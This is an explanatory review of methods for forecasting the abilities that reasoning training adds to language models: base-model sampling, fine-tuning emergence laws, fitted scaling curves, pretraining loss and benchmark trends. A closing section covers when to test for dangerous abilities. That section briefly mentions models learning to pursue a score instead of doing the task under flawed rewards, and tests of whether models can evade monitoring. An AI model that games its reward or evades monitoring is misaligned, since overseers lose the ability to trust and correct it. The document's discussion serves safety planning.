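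The first two measurements take more samples than a typical evaluation uses. If a strategy succeeds once in 1,000 attempts, a test with 30 problems and 16 attempts at each has a 62% chance of showing no successes. Researchers also need to sort the successes by method, because gradual improvement in an old strategy can hide the first appearances of a new one. The macros that Abdulsalam and colleagues studied, for example, became common only after thousands of iterations in which the model mostly improved at single steps.

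Changes in setup are easy to overlook. For example, DeepSeek doubled the response limit in DeepSeek-R1-Zero's training but reported no comparison run. A faulty checker can also delay progress. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026), when the checker rejected correct answers because of their format, the model first had to unlearn that format, then reached about the same level as with an accurate checker. On a graph, this delay could look like the late discovery of a strategy. When the checker accepted answers that were only approximately right, almost every rollout was earning the reward by about step 50, so there was little left to learn from and training stalled.

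A sudden improvement can have more than one cause in the same run. In the robot puzzles, Sun and colleagues scored programs as pass or fail, successes were rare, and the reward changed after the warm-up. The change in reward was necessary, because they had already shown that the pass-or-fail reward failed without the warm-up. A plot of the share of tests passed during the 450 flat steps would help show how much of the remaining suddenness came from scoring.

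Researchers can sometimes detect progress inside a network before its answers improve. In research on grokking, measures of the network's internal computation rose gradually while performance on new examples was still flat. But according to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, researchers typically build such measures by studying the finished model, then apply them to earlier checkpoints. They can use these measures to explain a jump afterwards, but not to anticipate a strategy that nobody has identified yet.

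## Methods for forecasting what reasoning training will add

Before a reasoning-training run, a developer can forecast what the model will be able to do afterwards by sampling the base model heavily, fine-tuning smaller models, or extrapolating from earlier results. These methods can predict scores fairly well over short ranges. Strategies are harder to predict because there is no data on a strategy that no model has used yet.

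### Heavy sampling of the base model

The most direct forecasting method is to give the base model many attempts at each problem. The forecaster assumes that training could make the model reliable on any problem it solves at least once, and that the model will not solve the rest even after training. This should work if training only makes the model produce its existing solutions more often.

The ProRL comparison by Wu and colleagues also tests the forecast that a trained model will solve the same questions as its starting model when both get many attempts. With thousands of attempts per question, the starting model solved 2,563 questions and failed on 841. With the same number of attempts, the second version of the trained model failed on 175 of the 2,563 (6.8%) and solved 48 of the 841 (5.7%). The forecast was therefore right for more than 90% of the questions in each group.

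The share of problems a base model can solve in many attempts is a poor predictor of the trained model's accuracy in a single attempt. With 256 attempts per problem, the base model that Zhang and colleagues studied solved 61.6% of the AIME problems from 2022 to 2025. This was a valid upper limit on the trained model's single-attempt accuracy, which was 19.32%, less than a third as high.

Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, came closer to testing whether base samples can predict strategies. They applied GRPO to Qwen3-14B-Base on 48,000 mathematics problems, then collected 16 responses each from the base and trained models to each of 240 questions. A language model described the route each response took, meaning how the response represented the problem and what main idea it used. The trained model used an average of 2.66 routes per question, compared with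 3.24 for the base model. But 12.7% of the trained model's responses followed a route that appeared in none of the base model's 16 responses to the same question.

One programming task was to find the places where one pattern occurs close to another. All 16 of the base model's responses compared the occurrences pair by pair, while 11 of the trained model's responses used binary search, which repeatedly halves a sorted list. The base model had used binary search on another task, so training probably extended a method the model already had to a new kind of problem. Some of the other approaches that seemed new may not have been, because an approach that the base model takes 5% of the time has a 44% chance of being absent from 16 samples.

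The result also depends on the training data, which can't be inferred from the base model's samples. When Cheng and colleagues added 5,000 coding problems to the mathematics training set, the change in pass@1024 on CodeContests, a set of programming problems, reversed direction. On the planning puzzle Boxnet, training on mathematics alone raised pass@1024 from 34.0% to 51.0%.

Forecasts based on sampling the pretrained model fail most clearly when training combines smaller steps into a procedure. In the rewrite grammar, a forecaster using this method would have predicted that the model could not learn to solve the hardest problems, but it solved such problems after reinforcement learning.

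More sampling would help, but it takes a lot of compute. To be 95% confident that a strategy appears in fewer than one rollout in a million, a developer needs to sample about 3 million rollouts without seeing it, which is more than half the number in DeepSeek-R1-Zero's entire training run.

Looking for the components of a strategy would take fewer samples than looking for the whole strategy. If a strategy needs three independent steps that each appear in 1% of attempts, a few hundred samples will probably contain all three steps, although the complete strategy appears only once in a million attempts. The forecaster still has to guess which combinations training will reward. In the grammar, that also depended on whether the pretraining data contained the steps in sequence.

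### Fine-tuning smaller models

*Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (2024) addressed a problem from before reasoning training became common. Nobody had a method for predicting when a larger model would succeed at a task if every current model performed at chance. Researchers can extrapolate scores quite accurately when current models are already improving at a task, but chance-level scores give them no trend to extend.

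To solve this, the researchers fine-tuned the smaller models on the task. On GSM8K, for example, fine-tuned models began to improve at a lower level of general ability than models that were only prompted. The researchers measured how this threshold moved with the amount of fine-tuning data and described the relationship with a formula they called an emergence law.

Suppose a model starts to succeed at a task after fine-tuning on 10,000 examples, and a model ten times as large needs only 100. If this trend continues, a model a hundred times as large as the first should need only one example, which a developer could put in the prompt. The forecaster can predict this before anyone has trained the largest model.

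The method requires a dataset for the task, so it can only forecast abilities that somebody has already thought of. It also predicts what a larger pretrained model will do when prompted, not what an outcome reward will add. Later experiments suggest that the two can differ widely. Gandhi and colleagues found that reinforcement learning improved Llama only half as much as Qwen on Countdown, yet Llama caught up after brief fine-tuning on example traces. Llama's ability to learn from examples would have been a poor predictor of what it could learn from reward alone.

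Fine-tuning on worked solutions can also overestimate what reinforcement learning will add, since the solutions may contain strategies that the model would not find for itself. When DeepSeek compared the two methods on Qwen2.5-32B, the model scored more than 25 points higher after fine-tuning than after reinforcement learning.

### Curves fitted to the training run

Once reasoning training is under way, its early results can help predict the later ones. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours studying how to do this. They fitted an S-shaped curve:

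R_C = R_0 + (A − R_0) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

Here *C* is the computation used so far, R_C is the average success rate at that point, and R_0 is the success rate before training. *A* is the ceiling that the curve approaches, C_mid is the computation needed to reach half of the total gain, and *B* controls how steeply the curve rises.

The researchers set aside 1,000 mathematics problems from the training collection and sampled 16 attempts at each every 100 steps. They fitted curves to the results, leaving out roughly the first 1,500 GPU-hours because that data made the fits unstable. In the largest run, which trained an 8-billion-parameter model for 100,000 GPU-hours, a curve fitted to the first half closely matched the second half. For Scout, a larger model from the Llama 4 family, they extrapolated from 16,000 GPU-hours to 45,000.

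The second half of a run can be easier to predict than the first. Suppose the success rate starts at 30%, the ceiling is 60%, C_mid is 4,000 GPU-hours and *B* is 1. The curve reaches 57.8% at 50,000 GPU-hours and 58.8% at 100,000, so a forecast of almost no change would also have been accurate.

Early data leave much more room for error. That curve and one with a ceiling of 75% and a C_mid of 6,000 are almost identical at 500 GPU-hours (33.3% and 33.5%) but nearly 14 percentage points apart at 100,000 GPU-hours.

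A fitted ceiling applies only to one model, dataset and training method. Khatri and colleagues raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61 just by using more precise arithmetic in the model's final layer. This helped because small rounding differences between the software that generated the rollouts and the software that updated the model had been distorting training. Model size also matters. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), which now covers this research, the larger model, Scout, matched the smaller model's performance with a sixth of the reinforcement learning computation.

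Cheng and colleagues tested similar curves on their own training runs. Extrapolation was reliable up to about twice the computation in mathematics, but less so in coding and planning. To explain the curves' shape, they propose a theoretical model in which a language model selects a strategy from a fixed library and then carries it out. Changes in which strategies it selects produce approximately S-shaped curves, so progress should be smooth if training only changed how often the language model used its existing strategies. The theory does not cover training that adds a strategy, because it assumes that the library is fixed.

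A curve that fits the average score well doesn't show that the model's strategies stayed the same. If a new strategy lets a model solve 20 more of 1,000 test problems, the average rises by 2 points, but fewer arithmetic mistakes could produce the same rise. Many such changes at different times could add up to a smooth curve even if each change was abrupt.

When one strategy solves most of the test problems, the curve can fail completely. In the robot-sorting puzzles, for example, a curve fitted to the long flat stretch could have had almost any ceiling.

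### Pretraining loss

Forecasts from pretraining loss can begin earlier, since developers know the loss before reasoning training starts. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, written for METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) analysed the loss data that OpenAI published in November. The data cover 13 models, all measured on text from OpenAI's own codebase. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, then by about 0.156 a year, 7.1 times as fast.

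The forecast depends heavily on which trend is extended. Lowering the loss from 0.76 to between 0.70 and 0.68, where OpenAI expects new abilities, would take about three to four years at the old rate and five to six months at the new one.

The new slope is uncertain because it depends on a few models released within one year. thezvi reports, but doubts, the philosopher Toby Ord's worry that the shape of the graph comes from how OpenAI measured the loss. OpenAI attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term research and investment in computation, and less to AI automating the work. It also points out that nobody knows the lowest loss a model could reach. Progress will appear to slow near that minimum, even if each small improvement brings a larger gain in ability.

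Loss is of little use for forecasting what reasoning training will add. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's loss curve in December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Kaplan writes that loss can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but does not depend on the reinforcement learning that follows. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reports in *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* that Kaplan compared OpenAI's losses with scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale.

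| Model | Pretraining loss | Index score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 differ by 22 points on the index but by only 0.002 in loss. GPT-4.5, which is not a reasoning model, had the lowest loss of the four and scored 10 points above GPT-4o. Loss was therefore informative about models without reasoning training, but ranking all four by loss would have put GPT-4.5 first instead of third. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, quotes Kaplan's conclusion that loss tends to give "a lower bound on model capabilities but not an upper bound".

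If a model develops a strategy during reasoning training without being shown it, that strategy cannot affect measurements the developer took beforehand. A lower loss may mean that the base model has more of the components the strategy needs, but the developer can't tell from the loss which ones.

### Trends across many benchmarks

Other forecasters extend the trend in released models' scores, which already include the effects of reasoning training. Apollo Research's *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, begun in the summer of 2024, before o1 was released, is an early example. It used a model's release date to predict its rating on Chatbot Arena, where people compare chatbots' answers, then used that rating to predict its score on tests of software engineering, cybersecurity and AI research. The researchers made a conservative forecast for simple agents, which did not use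 extra computation at answer time, and a higher one for agents with better tools and prompts. This was a sensible precaution, because the reasoning models that arrived soon afterwards gained much of their ability by using more computation on each answer.

AI progress sped up around the time reasoning models arrived. Epoch AI, in *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, found that the best score on its index began to rise about 90% faster in April 2024. Extending the earlier trend would have predicted only about half of the progress that followed. Reasoning training may not explain all of the speedup, because its estimated start was months before OpenAI released o1.

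METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model can complete, is a good test because the forecasts and results have dates. Task length here means how long the task takes a skilled person. METR's original estimate, according to *METR Time Horizons*, was that the horizon doubled every 7 months, though its report noted that progress might have sped up in 2024. Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, gives GPT-4's horizon as 4 minutes in March 2023. Doubling that figure every 7 months gives these predictions:

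| Model | Release | Predicted horizon | METR's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | December 2024 | 32 minutes | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | about 70 minutes | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 2 hours | 12 hours |

The first reasoning model was close to the old trend, but the trend's forecasts for later models had large errors. Using models released in 2024 and 2025, METR revised its estimate to a doubling about every 3.5 months. Starting from o1's 40 minutes, this faster rate predicts a little under 11 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, close to METR's estimate of 12. But METR's confidence interval for that model runs from 5 to 66 hours, so the result rules out the old rate but is only weak evidence about the new one.

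Lee explains that the interval is so wide because Claude Opus 4.6 could solve some of the hardest tasks in the test, so it failed too few to show where its ability ended. The problem remained in November, when METR published an update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*.

The best score on Epoch AI's index has continued to rise faster than expected. In September 2026, Epoch estimated that it had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024. Two months later, Epoch reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had beaten the trend with a score of 174. The previous record was 169, so the increase equalled about four months of progress at the earlier rate.

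Some forecasters expected AI progress to accelerate but underestimated by how much. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi reports that METR found capabilities at Anthropic had advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the preceding year and a half, with an interval of 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought AI's contribution to research probably caused most of the acceleration. The researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

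Forecasts have also been too high. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compares extrapolations of METR's chart with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. Between June and October 2026, the length of real tasks that OpenAI's models completed with 80% success grew much more slowly than those extrapolations implied. Real work is less well defined than benchmark tasks and harder to grade automatically. Reasoning training favours tasks with a reliable checker, so benchmark scores may improve faster than performance on real work.

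The same unevenness appears across benchmarks. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found faster progress on three of four measures and linked it to reasoning models. The exception was an index built from WeirdML V2, in which a model has only five attempts to submit working code and cannot use outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that developers had not focused reinforcement learning on such conditions.

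Unlike methods that examine a single model, an aggregate trend already includes the average effect of new strategies if training has been producing them at a steady rate, so the forecaster doesn't need to know what they are. But the trend predicts only the total. A developer worried about a particular ability, such as finding software vulnerabilities, cannot tell from an index whether the next few points of improvement will include it.

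### When to run safety tests

The disagreement over elicitation and composition affects when developers should test for dangerous abilities. If reasoning training only elicits, a developer can test the base model before training. The trained model should then rarely complete any dangerous task that the base model never completes despite heavy sampling and good prompts. This test may rule out too little to be useful, though, since a base model might produce one correct answer among hundreds of wrong ones. Finding that answer is easy when the task has an automatic checker, but slow and expensive when a specialist has to read every attempt.

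If training composes, the developer has to repeat the tests during the run. The simple growth model from the discussion of sudden jumps gives a rough idea of how often. In that model, successful use of a strategy starts at 1 in 10,000 rollouts and the odds double every 50 steps. A test with 1,000 attempts has a 95% chance of finding at least one success once the rate reaches 0.3%, which happens around step 245, about 420 steps before the rate passes 50%. A test with only 16 attempts doesn't have the same chance until the rate reaches 17%, about 115 steps before it passes 50%.

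Tests every 400 steps would therefore probably catch this strategy early if each used 1,000 attempts, but could easily miss its growth if each used 16. Developers would have less warning if the rise were more abrupt, as it was in the robot puzzles. They could respond by sampling more at each checkpoint, testing more often, or pausing training when a component of a dangerous procedure becomes much more reliable.

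A developer can also infer a new model's risk by comparing it with a model it has already evaluated, which the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, calls a relative capability assessment. For example, if the new model scores consistently lower on biology benchmarks than a model the developer judged safe to release, it may pose less risk. This inference is sound only for the version the developer tested, because further reasoning training could change the result even if the base model stays the same.

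OpenAI and Anthropic also disagree about which measurements should trigger a pause. OpenAI proposes that companies agree on limits based on loss and other measurements, and not cross them until they can monitor AI behaviour well enough. Kaplan objects that a limit on loss alone would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3. Such a limit could also encourage companies to rely more on reinforcement learning, where flawed rewards can teach models to pursue a score instead of doing the task. The objection about o3 holds even if reasoning training only elicits abilities the model already had, because o3's gains came with almost no change in loss.

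According to Faisal, Kaplan would instead combine a measure of ability after training, direct tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and a measure of how much AI is speeding up research. Anthropic also proposes that companies wait before using a new frontier model to develop its successors. This would give testers time to examine the finished model, including any strategies that appeared late in training. But they would still have to think of the right tests, and OpenAI acknowledges that it may not yet be testing for the abilities that come next.
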